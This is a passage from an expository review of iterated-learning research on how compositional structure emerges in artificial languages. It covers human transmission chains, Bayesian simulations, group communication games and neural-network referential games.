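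Beckner et al. ran that many chains, each with ten generations, recruiting participants through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Smith, in *Iterated learning and the evolution of compositional structure*, explains that the pictures showed one, two or three objects, in three shapes and three colours, so number replaced movement. Participants still learned from part of the language, and the researchers kept the ambiguity filter. Beckner et al. presented the task as a game of hide-and-seek and included attention checks.

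The languages again became more compositional, but the increase levelled off before the tenth generation. This makes the original increase much more credible and suggests that the later fall was a fluke. According to *Week 9 reading*, a course page from the University of Edinburgh, the original researchers agreed with the criticism of their small sample and were relieved that Experiment 2 replicated so well. It was their first experiment, and Kenny Smith says they "didn't really know what they were doing".

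The levelling off may mean that the languages had become regular enough for learners to copy them well, or that forgetting was destroying structure as fast as learners added it. The 2008 results make the second explanation plausible, because participants kept making errors after compositional structure had appeared. The online study kept the filter, so it does not show whether people would reach compositional languages without one.

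Beckner et al. also found, in both their own data and the 2008 data, that some features of the pictures gained systematic word parts before others, which they take as evidence about learners' biases. In the online chains, Smith mentions languages with one word part for shape and another for number. In the most regular chain from 2008, movement gained a systematic part first and shape last, even though shape had survived in some form in Experiment 1 after colour had disappeared. The order may therefore depend on which features compete, or on accidents in a particular chain, as well as on a general preference for naming some features before others.

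## How far do the results depend on rules set by the experimenter?

In the 2008 experiments, the researchers chose in advance the grid of features used to build the pictures, the size of the sample, the filter on repeated words and the kind of learner. Other researchers have changed these rules, though often several at once.

### Pictures that already fall into groups

A language with one word part for colour and another for movement looks less surprising when the experimenter made the pictures by combining colours and movements. Kirby had a similar worry about simulations in which every agent describes the world with the same ready-made features. He let his agents choose among eight sets of features, from one feature with 256 values to eight features with two values each, and ran 100 chains for 50 generations. On average, the final speakers could describe 45% of the objects with the eight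 two-valued features, 29% with five three-valued ones, and none with the sets of one, two or three features. The mixture of feature sets differed from run to run. The modeller therefore need not fix a single set of features, but these agents could still choose only from the eight sets Kirby gave them.

In *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014), Perfors and Navarro argue that languages reflect groupings in the things people talk about as well as learners' biases. They had described a supporting experiment in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (2011). It used invented words for 36 squares, in six sizes and six shades from black to white. The sizes and shades were evenly spaced in some chains, while other chains had a gap either between three small sizes and three large ones or between three dark shades and three light ones. Each chain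 had 20 participants and no filter. Participants learned words for half of the squares and then named all 36.

The number of words dropped quickly, as in other chains of this kind. To find out whether the remaining words divided the squares at the gap, Perfors and Navarro used a score that is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. These are the averages for the final languages:

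| Squares | Match with a division by size | Match with a division by shade |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in size | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Gap in shade | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Evenly spaced | −0.02 | 0.06 |

There were only two chains for each set of squares, but the difference is large and in the expected direction both times.

This seems to conflict with Griffiths and Kalish's proof that chains of samplers converge to their prior, whatever they talk about. The proof assumes that looking at the pictures, without hearing any words, tells a learner nothing about the language. In symbols, P(h | x) = P(h), where h is a language and x is the pictures. But someone who sees only small squares and large squares may well expect words for "small" and "large". If we drop the assumption, the chain settles at approximately

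sum over x of P(h | x) × Q(x)

where Q(x) is the probability of encountering the pictures x. This is the prior that learners have once they have looked at the pictures, averaged over the pictures they might see. It is approximate because the derivation assumes that every learner sees a representative sample.

Suppose learners start with a probability of 0.4 for a language with words for sizes and 0.6 for one with words for shades. They think squares with a gap in size are six times as likely in a world where people have words for sizes. Seeing such squares raises the probability of the size language to 0.4 × 6 / (0.4 × 6 + 0.6) = 0.8. In the long run, about 80% of chains would use the size language instead of 40%.

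If all learners see the same pictures, as they nearly do in a laboratory, we can treat P(h | x) as the prior and the original proof still holds. Perfors and Navarro reply that people outside the laboratory do not all see the same things. In either case, a laboratory chain reveals people's biases about the pictures the experimenter chose, which may differ from their biases about language in general.

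### Triangles without ready-made categories

Carr and colleagues replaced the grid with triangles, which their program drew by joining three random points in a box and marking one corner with a dot. There are about six quadrillion possible triangles, and no list of features defines them. Each participant saw 48 triangles with their words, three times each, and then named 96 new ones. Half of the new triangles were used to teach the next participant, and the other half were the same for everyone so that the researchers could compare languages. Because all the test triangles were new, participants couldn't rely on remembering individual pairs of triangles and words.

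The usual structure score needs distances between meanings, so the researchers asked other people to rate how different the triangles looked. They also added a score for structure inside words. To calculate it, they kept triangles with the same word together and shuffled the words among these groups. This score is high only if similar groups have similar words.

Their first experiment had four chains of ten people and no limit on repeating words. The 48 original words shrank to six or seven in three chains, and in the fourth, every triangle ended up as *mika*. In one chain, *fama* meant medium-sized thin triangles and *fod* meant large open ones. The boundaries varied between chains, but participants generally paid attention to shape and size and ignored position and rotation. The people who rated the triangles without learning any words did much the same. Shared categories can therefore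 arise when the experimenter has not drawn any boundaries, although people's perception partly shapes those categories. The words showed no sign of internal structure.

In the second experiment, participants could use each word for at most three of the 48 triangles that they passed on. If they tried to use it a fourth time, they had to enter a different word, so the next learner always received at least 16 words. Carr and colleagues expected meaningful word parts to emerge, as they had with the 2008 filter, but found none. The categories were also weaker than before, and transmission error fell only from 80% to 66%. The most structured language used 14 words for the shared set of triangles, but these fell into about five groups of similar words.

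The rule may explain some of this. A participant who recognises five kinds of triangle has to name nearly ten of each, and so needs three or four words for each kind. The message requires the participant to use another word but gives no reason to distinguish one thin triangle from another.

The third experiment gave participants a reason to use different words for different triangles. Pairs learned the same words separately, then took turns naming a triangle for their partner to find among six, sharing ten points for each success. Transmission error fell from 80% to 50%, and two of the four chains developed structure inside words. In one of these chains, most words combined two or three of the units *ba*, *da*, *fa*, *ma* and *piku*. *Piku* usually indicated a small or thin triangle, and the three thinnest were called *pikupiku*. *Da* at the start of a word usually meant a large, open triangle,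 but in the middle it often meant that the triangle was on the right of the box.

Every such rule had exceptions. Some parts of words had no clear meaning, like the *fa* in *pikufapiku*, and many participants could not explain how their language worked. Even the best pair identified only 46 of 96 triangles, compared with 16 expected from guessing. The structure inside words also faded after about the sixth generation. Carr and colleagues therefore hesitate to call these languages compositional.

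### Other ways to bar repeated words

Raviv and Arnon, in *Systematicity, but not compositionality*, ran four versions of the 2008 design with 430 Hebrew-speaking children and adults. Participants learned the words for eight or nine of 12 cartoon aliens, then named all 12 by choosing from eight syllables. In two versions, a program filtered out repeated words and added replacements when necessary so that every learner saw at least eight different words.

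With the filter, structure did not increase even among adults when the aliens differed in type, colour and number (one alien or a group). It did increase among adults when the aliens differed only in type and movement, which also made 12 combinations. One chain reached a perfectly regular language and passed it on without error from generation 8 to generation 10. Each word began with *gu*, *di* or *šu* for the type of alien, continued with a meaningless *ki*, and ended with *šu*, *di*, *bal* or nothing for the movement. For example, *gukibal* meant a spiralling alien of the first type. The *ki* resembles the redundant letters that Brighton and colleagues found in their simulated languages.

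Raviv and Arnon reduced the number of features to make the language easier to learn. They also replaced colour and number with movement, which they considered more noticeable, and tested students aged 20 to 31 instead of museum visitors aged 18 to 66. Any of these changes could have helped the students succeed where the visitors had failed.

In *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* (2021), Kempe, Gauvrit and colleagues replaced letters with sequences of high and low tones, or of blue and orange dots. Participants had to name eight shapes, each spiky or round, large or small, and dark or light, so a perfect language would have needed only three tones or dots per signal. Anyone who repeated a signal had to make up another.

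Across 24 chains of ten people, compositional structure increased in the early generations and then declined. The average score never passed the threshold for statistical significance, and none of the 240 languages used the simple three-tone code. Kempe and colleagues suggest that learners could not tell which parts of a sequence carried meaning. In the most structured languages, the first tone or dot usually indicated whether the shape was spiky or round, but the next participant could easily miss this.

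Letters and syllables, unlike tones, give literate people familiar units to attach meanings to. If this explanation is right, using written words was another rule that favoured structure in the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Treatment of repeated words | Things to name | Structure inside words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, with filter | Program removed them before the next lesson | 27 pictures, three features | Clear in one of four chains, partial in another |
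| Raviv and Arnon, three features | Program removed or replaced them | 12 aliens | No increase |
| Raviv and Arnon, two features | Program removed or replaced them | 12 aliens | Increase among adults only |
| Carr and colleagues, second experiment | Program asked for another word after three uses | Random triangles | None |
| Kempe and colleagues | Program asked for another signal after one use | Eight shapes, three features | Weak rise, then fall |

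In the table, regular word parts appear only in experiments where a program changed the data without telling anyone. Participants who have to invent a word on the spot may add noise. But the experiments also differ in their pictures and signals, so this explanation is a guess.

### How much learners see

Kempe and colleagues taught the complete set of signals, as Cornish had in one experiment. They point out that a random half of a language may leave out its emerging patterns, whereas parents' speech to small children tends to emphasise them.

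Experiments also differ in how often they repeat each pair. Participants saw each one six times in 2008, three times in the triangle experiments and usually twice in Raviv and Arnon's. Raviv and Arnon suspect that this short exposure explains why their three-feature version failed.

Kempe and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training with the tones. Some participants could finish training after two rounds in which they got three of the eight shapes right, while others needed to get five right. The stricter rule raised the average amount of training from 48 trials to 78 but made no difference to compositional structure. Little structure emerged in either group, so the amount of training might still matter where structure does emerge.

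Training did affect signal length. Large shapes had longer signals than small ones only after short training. Kempe and colleagues suggest that people who memorise signals by rote have less need to look for natural associations of this kind.

### Children and adults

The children in Raviv and Arnon's study were aged six and a half to twelve, with an average of about nine. Without the filter, they did much the same as adults. Their vocabularies shrank, sometimes to two or three words, and the remaining words could form a pattern. In one chain, the last three children called every red alien *ditaz* and every blue one *balšu*.

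With the filter, the children's languages became neither easier to learn nor more structured, even when the children had one more exposure to each word than the adults. In the version with two features, 18% of their languages had a significant structure score, compared with 34% of the adults', but the next child often lost the pattern.

Raviv and Arnon suggest that children may have weaker or different preferences for structure, or may have the same preferences but learn the words less well. In the two-feature version, 63% of the children's errors were words from the lesson used for the wrong alien. This fits poor learning, because a child who mixes up the aliens has little chance of noticing that an ending goes with a movement, but it does not rule out weaker preferences.

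The result is awkward for the theory because children are the main learners of real languages. But Raviv and Arnon cite research on Nicaraguan Sign Language, a new language that deaf people created, which found that signers who encountered it before the age of ten use more structure than those who started later. Those children had far more than two or three exposures to each sign. Kempe and colleagues also mention a study in which children created some structure with gestures. Still, the museum experiments show that we cannot assume children would do what the adults did in 2008.

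### What a listener has to tell apart

When a signal has to help someone identify something, the experimenter also chooses the alternatives. Winters, Kirby and Smith (2014), in *Languages adapt to their contextual niche*, used a game in which a description had to distinguish one picture from another, and varied whether shape was useful for this. Some of the resulting languages expressed only certain features, some were holistic, and some had compound signals that identified both the category and the individual.

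If the two pictures shown together always have different shapes, a word for the shape is enough to tell them apart. If they always have the same shape, naming it doesn't help, and the speaker needs something that identifies the individual picture. If the shapes differ only some of the time, it helps to be able to express both the shape and the individual. Winters and colleagues conclude that languages gradually came to encode the information that speakers needed in their situation. An experimenter can therefore influence whether a compositional language emerges by choosing which pictures appear together.

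### Do the experiments return the structure that experimenters put in?

Carr and colleagues raise the possibility that a chain only transfers structure from the pictures to the words. They also discuss a colour-naming experiment by Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, in which participants had to use a fixed number of words, between two and six. After 13 generations, the three-word languages distinguished dark, light and red, a pattern also found in real languages. But the experimenters had chosen the number of words, and participants already had colour words in their native languages.

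The categories that emerge depend partly on the stimuli the experimenter chooses. When Perfors and Navarro moved a gap in the stimuli from size to shade, the boundaries between words moved with it. Yet the triangles had no gaps, and participants still developed shared categories. Perfors and Navarro also argue that learners see many objects before they know the words for them, so we can reasonably expect words to fit the groupings in the world. If so, languages that follow such groupings are not just an artefact of the laboratory.

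It is harder to argue that the experimenter's rules produced the meaningful word parts. A grid of features is not enough, because the 2008 chains without a filter used the same 27 pictures and ended with between two and five words. The children in Raviv and Arnon's study had both a grid and a filter but did not build compositional languages. Participants who did build them had to find the connection between sounds and features themselves, usually over several generations.

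Still, a regular system may require the grid. In all of these experiments, languages had a consistent word part for each feature value only when the experimenters had built the pictures from those values. Without a grid, the pairs who named triangles produced word parts in only half of the chains, and the parts were unreliable.

Carr and colleagues reply that many real words are like this. English words beginning with *sn-* often have something to do with the nose (*sneeze*, *sniff*, *snout*), but *sn-* is not a regular word part. The meanings of complex words also often drift away from those of their parts. This is a good defence of the triangle languages as models of vocabulary, but it is less helpful for phrases like "cyan pentagon", whose regularity iterated learning was supposed to explain. Carr and colleagues accept that sentences need to be highly compositional.

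The comparison with the 2008 experiment also leaves open which rule caused the different results. Carr and colleagues suggest that participants could not transfer structure from triangles that had none, but they note that their limit of three uses differed from the original filter. Testing the triangles with the original filter, and the 27 pictures with the limit of three, would separate the two explanations.

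## Are new generations necessary, or is communication enough?

The 2015 study by Kirby and colleagues replaces the ambiguity filter with real communication. They argue that learning by newcomers pushes a language to be compressible, meaning that a short description can cover all of it, while communication pushes it to be expressive. Degenerate languages are compressible but not expressive, and holistic languages are the reverse. A compositional language is the compromise because it has a fairly short description and still distinguishes every meaning.

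If this is right, a compositional language needs both new learners and communication. Later researchers have mostly disputed the need for new learners.

### Simple languages and ambiguous words

Smith and colleagues published a first version of the model in 2013. It has the four meanings, four two-letter signals and 256 possible languages described earlier. The learners are Bayesian, and their prior favours simple languages. At the setting used in the paper, the formula for the prior comes down to this:

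weight of a language = (product of n! over all its words) × 2^k

Here n is the number of meanings that a word covers, and k is how many of the four feature values (red, blue, circle, square) always go with the same letter in the expected position. The degenerate language has one word for four meanings and perfectly consistent letters, so its weight is 24 × 16 = 384. Working through all 256 languages gives these shares:

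| Type of language | Number of languages | Weight of each | Share of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 4 | 384 | 27% |
| Compositional | 4 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Holistic | 12 | 1 | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the remaining 71% belongs to languages in which some word has more than one meaning. Learners estimate the mixture of languages used around them, starting with a strong expectation that one language predominates.

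Speakers can also avoid ambiguity. A speaker has three things in view and must pick out one of them. The usual word for it gets a weight of

0.95 × (1/a)^γ

where a is the number of things in view that the word fits and γ is the strength of the speaker's aversion to ambiguity. The other three words share a weight of 0.05, and the program then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With γ = 0, the speaker uses the usual word 95% of the time, however ambiguous it is. With γ = 3, a speaker of the degenerate language, whose word fits all three things, uses it only 41% of the time and otherwise picks another word at random. This speaker has no better word available, but the random choices stop the degenerate language from lasting.

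In each generation, two agents learn from the same 20 examples and then talk for 40 rounds, taking turns to speak. The 20 signals that one of them produced become the next set of examples. In some runs a new pair replaces the old one each generation, and in others the same pair continues, learning from its own output. Every run starts with a holistic language and lasts 100 generations.

| Learners | Aversion to ambiguity | Runs | Languages that dominated |
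|---|---|---|---|
| New pair each generation | γ = 0 | 20 | Degenerate |
| Same pair throughout | γ = 3 | 50 | The original holistic ones |
| New pair each generation | γ = 3 | 50 | Compositional |

The prior and the pressure to avoid ambiguity together account for the last row. Avoiding ambiguity favours languages with four distinct words. These hold only about 2% of the prior, but compositional languages make up 59% of that share, so learners who must have distinct words tend to end up with regular ones. The outcome differs from the prior as a whole, probably because the proof that samplers converge to their prior assumes that learners know how speakers choose their words. In this model, newcomers learn from signals without the context that led a speaker to avoid a word.

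The fixed pair is stuck for a different reason. Each agent remembers its 80 most recent observations, about two generations' worth, so it soon forgets the original lesson. But by then the agents have produced plenty of new evidence for the same language.

Unseen meanings play almost no part in these results, because with 20 examples of four meanings, only about one lesson in 80 would leave a meaning out. The pressure towards simplicity comes from newcomers who have little evidence and fall back on their prior, whereas in the earlier simulations it came largely from meanings the learner had never heard expressed.

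The 2015 version of the model measures simplicity by the number of bits needed to write down a language's grammar. Kirby and Tamariz (2022), in *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality*, apply the same measure to lists of four words, where the arithmetic is easy:

L = −sum of log2(p) over all the characters

where p is the share of the text that a character makes up. The list *ac ac ac ac* uses two letters equally often, so each costs one bit and the list takes 8 bits, leaving out the gaps between words. *Ac ad bc bd* uses four letters and takes 16 bits, and *ac bd pr qs* uses eight and takes 24. The list that reuses its letters falls between the other two, just as a compositional grammar falls between a degenerate and a holistic one. With this prior, the 2015 model produced the same three outcomes.

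### Chains of pairs and pairs who stayed

Kirby and colleagues then ran the comparison with people, using 12 pictures that combined three shapes with four textures. Two participants learned the same set of random words and then played a game over networked computers. The director sent a word for a picture, and the matcher tried to find that picture among several. They swapped roles during the game. In the chains, a new pair then learned the words that one of the players had last used for each picture. In the other condition, the same two people kept playing.

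The chains developed compositional languages, with one part of the word for shape and another for texture. Tamariz and Kirby (2016), in *The cultural evolution of language*, reproduce a final language whose words begin with *ege*, *mega* or *gamane* and either end in *-wawa*, *-wuwu* or *-wawu* or have no suffix. The only real exception is *wulagi*, which seems to stand where *mega-wawu* would fit the pattern. The pairs who stayed together hardly changed their words, which remained holistic.

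Kirby uses the model to answer the objection that participants were only rebuilding English. The model's agents have no earlier language but produce the same pattern, so transmission and communication could be enough to produce it.

The starting point is a more serious limitation. The fixed pairs began with a different word for every picture and had only 12 words to remember, so they had little reason to change a vocabulary that already worked. The experiment shows that two people will keep a usable holistic vocabulary, but not that they would invent one if they started from nothing.

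In a 2007 experiment by Selten and Warglien, pairs of people made up codes for shapes and patterns from strings of consonants such as *RZ*, and 12% of the pairs developed compositional codes. So two people can build such a language without newcomers, but most pairs in that experiment did not.

### Groups that built a language in one generation

In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission* (2019), Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari accepted that a compositional language needs both pressures but argued that ordinary conversation can supply them. People talk to many partners with different habits and keep meeting new things to talk about, both of which make it hard to get by with a separate word for everything. In the 2015 experiment, each person had one partner and saw all 12 pictures repeatedly, so there was no bottleneck of unseen items and memorising the words was feasible.

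The newcomers in the 2015 chains also saw every picture, but their languages still became compositional. The lack of a bottleneck helps explain why the fixed pairs could keep holistic languages, but a chain can develop structure without gaps in the sample.

Raviv and colleagues tested their idea with six groups of four Dutch speakers. Each group had to name 23 scenes in which one of four unfamiliar shapes moved in some direction. Each scene also had its own fill pattern, so a group could have given every scene an unrelated name based on its pattern. The direction was an angle, so people could divide up the directions as they liked.

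The group first made up nonsense words for eight scenes, with each member naming two. They then played seven rounds of a guessing game, changing partners after every round. One player typed a description, and the other chose among eight scenes. The total number of scenes grew by three each round, from eight in the first to 23 in the sixth. After the seventh round, each person described all 23 scenes alone. The group shared a score and competed with other groups for a prize.

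| Measure | Change over the rounds | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | From about 29% to 58% in the fitted model (chance is 12.5%) | 0.001 |
| Similarity between different people's words for a scene | Up 0.027 per round | 0.067 |
| Similarity between one round's words and the next's | Up 0.028 per round | 0.061 |
| Topographic similarity | Rose steadily, reaching about 0.6 in some groups | 0.002 |

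The increase in structure is the clearest linguistic change, and it is significant with either of the two standard errors the paper reports. The groups did not fully agree on a common language. Even in the final test, different people's words for a scene shared only about half of their characters.

In the sixth group, one participant called a shape moving up and to the right *hakima-hi-mwahp*. *Hakima* meant the shape, *hi* meant up and *mwahp* meant right, while *na* meant down and *hinn* meant left. *Hakima* had begun as the name of a single scene and had spread to every scene with that shape. Other groups divided the directions differently, and one used seven directions with a single letter for each. Topographic similarity alone cannot show that words have parts, so Raviv and colleagues used a segmentation algorithm to check that the recurring parts of words went with particular shapes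 and directions.

Words for scenes introduced later also settled faster. Scenes introduced in the second round had a stability score of 0.35, compared with 0.49 for those introduced in the sixth. This is what one would expect if people could build names for new scenes from parts their partners already knew.

These people were all learning throughout the game, even though nobody new joined the group. Each partner brought unfamiliar words, and each new scene required a word that nobody had yet heard. The new scenes closely resemble the gaps in a learner's sample in a chain. In both cases, someone has to name a thing without having heard its name, and the listener can understand a regular name more easily than an arbitrary one.

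### Partners, scenes and community size

To separate the effect of changing partners from that of new scenes, Raviv and colleagues combined the six groups with 18 others that had played a longer version of the game. Six of the added groups had four members and 12 had eight, bringing the combined sample to 144 people. Structure again rose over the rounds, mostly during the first half of the longer game.

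When the analysis included both the number of partners and the number of scenes, each additional partner was associated with an increase of 0.04 in topographic similarity. Someone who had met seven partners would therefore be expected to score about 0.24 higher than someone who had met one, a large difference when the average was 0.54. Each additional scene added 0.0001, which is effectively nothing, although the number of scenes did predict structure when analyzed alone.

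This evidence favours changing partners over new scenes as the source of structure, but it does not come from a controlled comparison. Every group both changed partners and received new scenes, so no pairs stayed together while the set of scenes grew, and no group had a fixed set. Both factors also increased during the early rounds, when structure was growing fastest, so the analysis has to separate their effects statistically. Raviv and colleagues suggest testing each factor separately. They also cite an experiment in which pairs communicated by silent gesture, and the gestures became more systematic when new meanings appeared.

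If partners do matter, larger communities should have more regular languages. Raviv and colleagues note that, in surveys of the world's languages, those with more speakers tend to have more transparent and regular structures. These surveys can't isolate the effect of the number of partners, however, because widely spoken languages also tend to have many adult learners, who find irregular forms difficult.

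In a master's thesis from Amsterdam, *How Cultural Transmission and Individual Learning Shape the Emergence of Compositionality*, Keur (2026) reproduced the trade-off between compressibility and expressivity in simulations with Bayesian agents. Neither the size of the population nor the structure of its social network seemed to matter. Keur suggests that the model may have allowed too little variety in what agents heard. This is plausible, since Raviv and colleagues think additional partners matter because they bring different words, a difficulty that agents who all speak much alike would not create for one another.

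The number of teachers did matter in Keur's model. When agents learned from several teachers, a preference for compositional languages could emerge even with a relatively weak bias towards simplicity. This result makes the 2015 account easier to accept, because the account no longer requires people to strongly prefer short descriptions. The result also fits the group experiments, in which each person learned from several others.

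The age of the teacher may matter too. Kirby and Tamariz simulated a population in which agents steadily died and newcomers replaced them. In one version the newcomers learned from the oldest agent, and in the other from an agent halfway through its life, which was still learning. Structure evolved faster when the teacher was the younger agent. The model concerns words built from reusable sounds that have no meaning of their own, rather than from meaningful parts, but it has the same two pressures as the 2015 model.

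Kirby and Tamariz use the result to explain a difference between two young sign languages of about the same age. Israeli Sign Language, which developed in a deaf community, builds its signs from a small stock of reusable handshapes, movements and locations. Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, which developed in a village, does not appear to. In a school, deaf children learn from other children, whereas in a village they may learn more from older relatives. This remains a hypothesis because there are no detailed records of who learned from whom in either community.

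### What newcomers add

The group experiments show that structured language can emerge without newcomers, but they leave open whether newcomers make a difference. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission*, tested this in a task without words or meanings. Participants watched a sequence of 12 flashes in four colours on a tablet, then tapped it out from memory. In the chains, one person's 60 attempts became the next person's 60 sequences. In the other condition, one person did ten rounds of 30 sequences, and their attempts in each round became their sequences for the next, without their knowing it.

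The first experiment had ten chains of ten people and 20 people working alone, and the second had 150 people in chains and 30 alone. The sequences became more structured over the generations in both conditions, but the chains produced more structure. This was measured partly by how far a program could compress the sequences and how deeply it could nest repeated chunks inside larger ones.

In the first experiment, however, accuracy improved more among the people who worked alone, so structure was not simply a by-product of sequences becoming easier to reproduce. One likely reason is that someone who has done the task 300 times can remember an awkward sequence that a beginner would forget, so awkward sequences survive longer. The fixed pairs in the 2015 experiment may have kept their unrelated words for the same reason. The chains also had more sequences per generation than the individuals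 (60 versus 30), so the larger set might explain part of the difference.

Chains can also produce structure more complex than words with two or three parts. In *Compositional hierarchical structure evolves through cultural transmission*, Saldana, Kirby and colleagues (2019) tested whether sentence-like descriptions would emerge if the scenes were complicated enough to need them. In a typical scene, a group of squares slid towards a circle. The 80 scenes varied in the shape and number of the objects and in which one moved towards the other. The movement was a slide or a bounce, made once or repeatedly, and in some scenes there was nothing to move towards.

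In the first of two experiments, four chains of eight English speakers started with random strings. Each participant saw 44 of the 80 scenes three times each, with their descriptions, and then described scenes under a strict rule against ambiguity. Saldana and colleagues report that compositional hierarchical structure evolved in these experiments, with smaller meaningful units combining into larger ones.

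A language that describes both objects in the same way suited these scenes because it needs only eight pieces (two each for shape, number, motion and repetition) and some way to show which object moves. A learner can use the phrase for "group of squares" in either role. The experimenters had designed the scenes so that the same kinds of object appeared in both roles, so the descriptions partly reflect the structure of the scenes. Because the first experiment had no fixed group for comparison, it shows what newcomers can achieve but not that a group needs them.

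### Two pressures with several sources

In all of these experiments with meanings, regular word parts appeared when one pressure made a list of unrelated words hard to maintain and another kept the words distinct. The evidence for both pressures is strong, since removing either one produced degenerate or holistic languages in both the models and the experiments. The 2015 account goes further by attributing the first pressure only to learning by new generations and the second only to communication.

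The pressure towards simplicity can come from newcomers with little practice, as the 2015 chains show, or from a sample with gaps, as in the earlier simulations. It can also arise within one generation, as in the groups of four and eight, where having several partners seems to matter more than having a growing number of things to name. Two people with a small, fixed set of pictures face little of this pressure, which would explain why compositional codes were rare among Selten and Warglien's pairs and absent from the fixed pairs of 2015.

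Words can also stay distinct without communication, as they did with the 2008 filter and in simulated learners with a bias against ambiguity. Communication is still the most natural source of this distinctness, because it gives speakers a reason to care about it. But it doesn't guarantee regular word parts, which developed in only half of the chains in the triangle experiment.

Nicaraguan Sign Language suggests that both communication and new generations contribute to compositional structure. Raviv and colleagues point out that all the children in the group that first created the language could combine signs into sentences. More than a fifth of them also expressed the manner and the path of a movement with separate signs, as in "roll" and "down". The language therefore had compositional structure before any new generation learned it. Later groups of children, who learned from the earlier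 ones, made this structure more regular and extended it inside words.

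## Does iterated learning make neural-network agents' languages compositional?

In experiments with people, it is hard to separate the effects of newcomers from those of conversation, because nobody can restart a group with blank memories. With neural networks, a programmer can erase what one agent has learned, leave its partner unchanged and repeat the comparison many times. Three papers from 2019 and 2020 did this in different ways, and the use of iterated learning with networks that invent their own signals began with them.

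### The referential game

All three papers use some form of referential game, in which one agent describes something and another has to identify it. The game descends from one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 to explain how conventions arise. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) summarises his argument that if a sender and a receiver both gain whenever they coordinate, it is rational for them to stick to any signals that work, however arbitrary.

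Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, use a simple version with 32 objects, which combine eight colours with four shapes. A round runs as follows:

1. The speaker, a neural network, receives an object such as a red circle, encoded as a row of ones and zeros that marks its colour and its shape.
2. The speaker produces a signal of two symbols from an alphabet of eight.
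3. The listener, a second network, receives the signal and five objects, and picks one.
4. If the listener picks the speaker's object, both networks receive a reward of 1. Otherwise they receive nothing.

The learning algorithm makes rewarded choices more likely in the future and adds a small bonus for variety so that the networks keep trying alternatives. The symbols mean nothing at the start, and a listener guessing at random is right 20% of the time.

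The reward depends only on telling objects apart, so a holistic language can earn the same reward as a compositional one. Perkins (2021) notes in *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* that the agents of Lazaridou and colleagues succeeded in over 98% of rounds with a topographic similarity of only 0.16 to 0.26. Researchers therefore added new learners to see whether this would make the signals more regular.

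### A chain with three phases

The closest neural counterpart to a chain of people comes from Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*. Simon Kirby is one of the authors. Their objects combine eight colours with eight shapes, and in the basic version signals have two symbols. Each generation starts with a new speaker and a new listener, both with random connections, and has three phases:

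1. In the learning phase, the speaker trains briefly on object-signal pairs recorded from the previous speaker. The listener then practises by playing the game with this speaker, which does not change while the listener learns.
2. In the interacting phase, the two play the game together and both learn from their successes.
3. In the transmitting phase, the speaker names the objects, and the program stores the pairs for the next generation.

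The first generation learns from random object-signal pairs. The learning phase passes the language on to the next generation, and the interacting phase removes signals that don't identify their objects.

The argument for why structure should grow treats the speaker as a probability distribution over languages. For each object x, the speaker gives every possible signal m a probability, and the probability of a whole language is the product over all N objects:

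P(language) = P(m₁ | x₁) × P(m₂ | x₂) × … × P(m_N | x_N)

Before training, all languages are about equally probable, so a compositional one is very unlikely. With 64 objects and 64 possible signals, about 10^89 languages give each object its own signal. By Ren and colleagues' formula, only about three billion of these are perfectly compositional.

The quantity of interest is the expected topographic similarity, E, which is the average over all languages weighted by their probability. The argument follows E through one generation:

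- E after learning ≥ E of the recorded pairs
- E after interacting = E after learning
- E of the newly recorded pairs = E after interacting

Together, these imply that E never falls from one generation to the next.

The first line depends on networks learning regular languages faster, which Ren and colleagues illustrate with four objects. In a compositional language, *aa* means blue box, *ba* red box, *ab* blue circle and *bb* red circle. A holistic language swaps the words for the two boxes. Suppose the speaker trains on blue circle and *ab*, a pair that both languages share. This makes an initial *a* more likely for similar objects too, including the blue box, which is correct in the compositional language but wrong in the holistic one. (It also makes an initial *a* more likely for the red circle, which is equally wrong in both.) The speaker therefore learns more of the compositional language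 from the same example. The next section covers the theory behind this difference.

Ren and colleagues concede that the first line of the argument "is not a strict corollary" of the difference in speed, and that it depends on training the speaker for a suitable time. The second line rests on the assumption that the game favours neither compositional nor holistic languages. But in their tests, if the listener had not practised first, topographic similarity began to fall as soon as play started, because the untrained listener disrupted what the speaker had learned. The argument also shows only that E should not fall, so experiments are needed to measure how far it rises.

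### How much structure the chain produced

Ren and colleagues first compared how quickly new networks learned a perfectly regular language and a shuffled version with a topographic similarity of 0.21. Both speakers and listeners learned the regular one faster. A speaker trained on an irregular language also went through a stage in which its signals were more regular than the ones it was trained on. With more training, it copied the irregularities too.

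The length of the learning phase should therefore matter, and it did. These are averages over the last ten of 80 generations:

| Training rounds for each new speaker | Successful games | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 0.20 |
| 200 | 83% | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 95% | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 95% | 0.84 |

After 100 rounds, the speaker has learned too little to pass anything on, so each generation practically starts again. After 8,000, it copies so faithfully that the language has less room to improve. A wide range of settings still works, since even 8,000 rounds gave far more structure than the 0.3 or so that agents reached when they were never replaced.

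Here are parts of two final languages, one from a run that replaced both agents in every generation and one from a run that replaced neither:

| Object | Both replaced: blue | green | cyan | Neither replaced: blue | green | cyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | *aa* | *ea* | *ba* | *aa* | *fh* | *af* |
| Circle | *ab* | *eb* | *bb* | *da* | *df* | *hb* |
| Square | *af* | *ef* | *bf* | *ae* | *fb* | *be* |
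| Star | *ac* | *ec* | *bc* | *ad* | *fd* | *de* |

In the first language, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape, with few exceptions among the 64 objects. Its topographic similarity is 0.93, compared with 0.23 for the second language.

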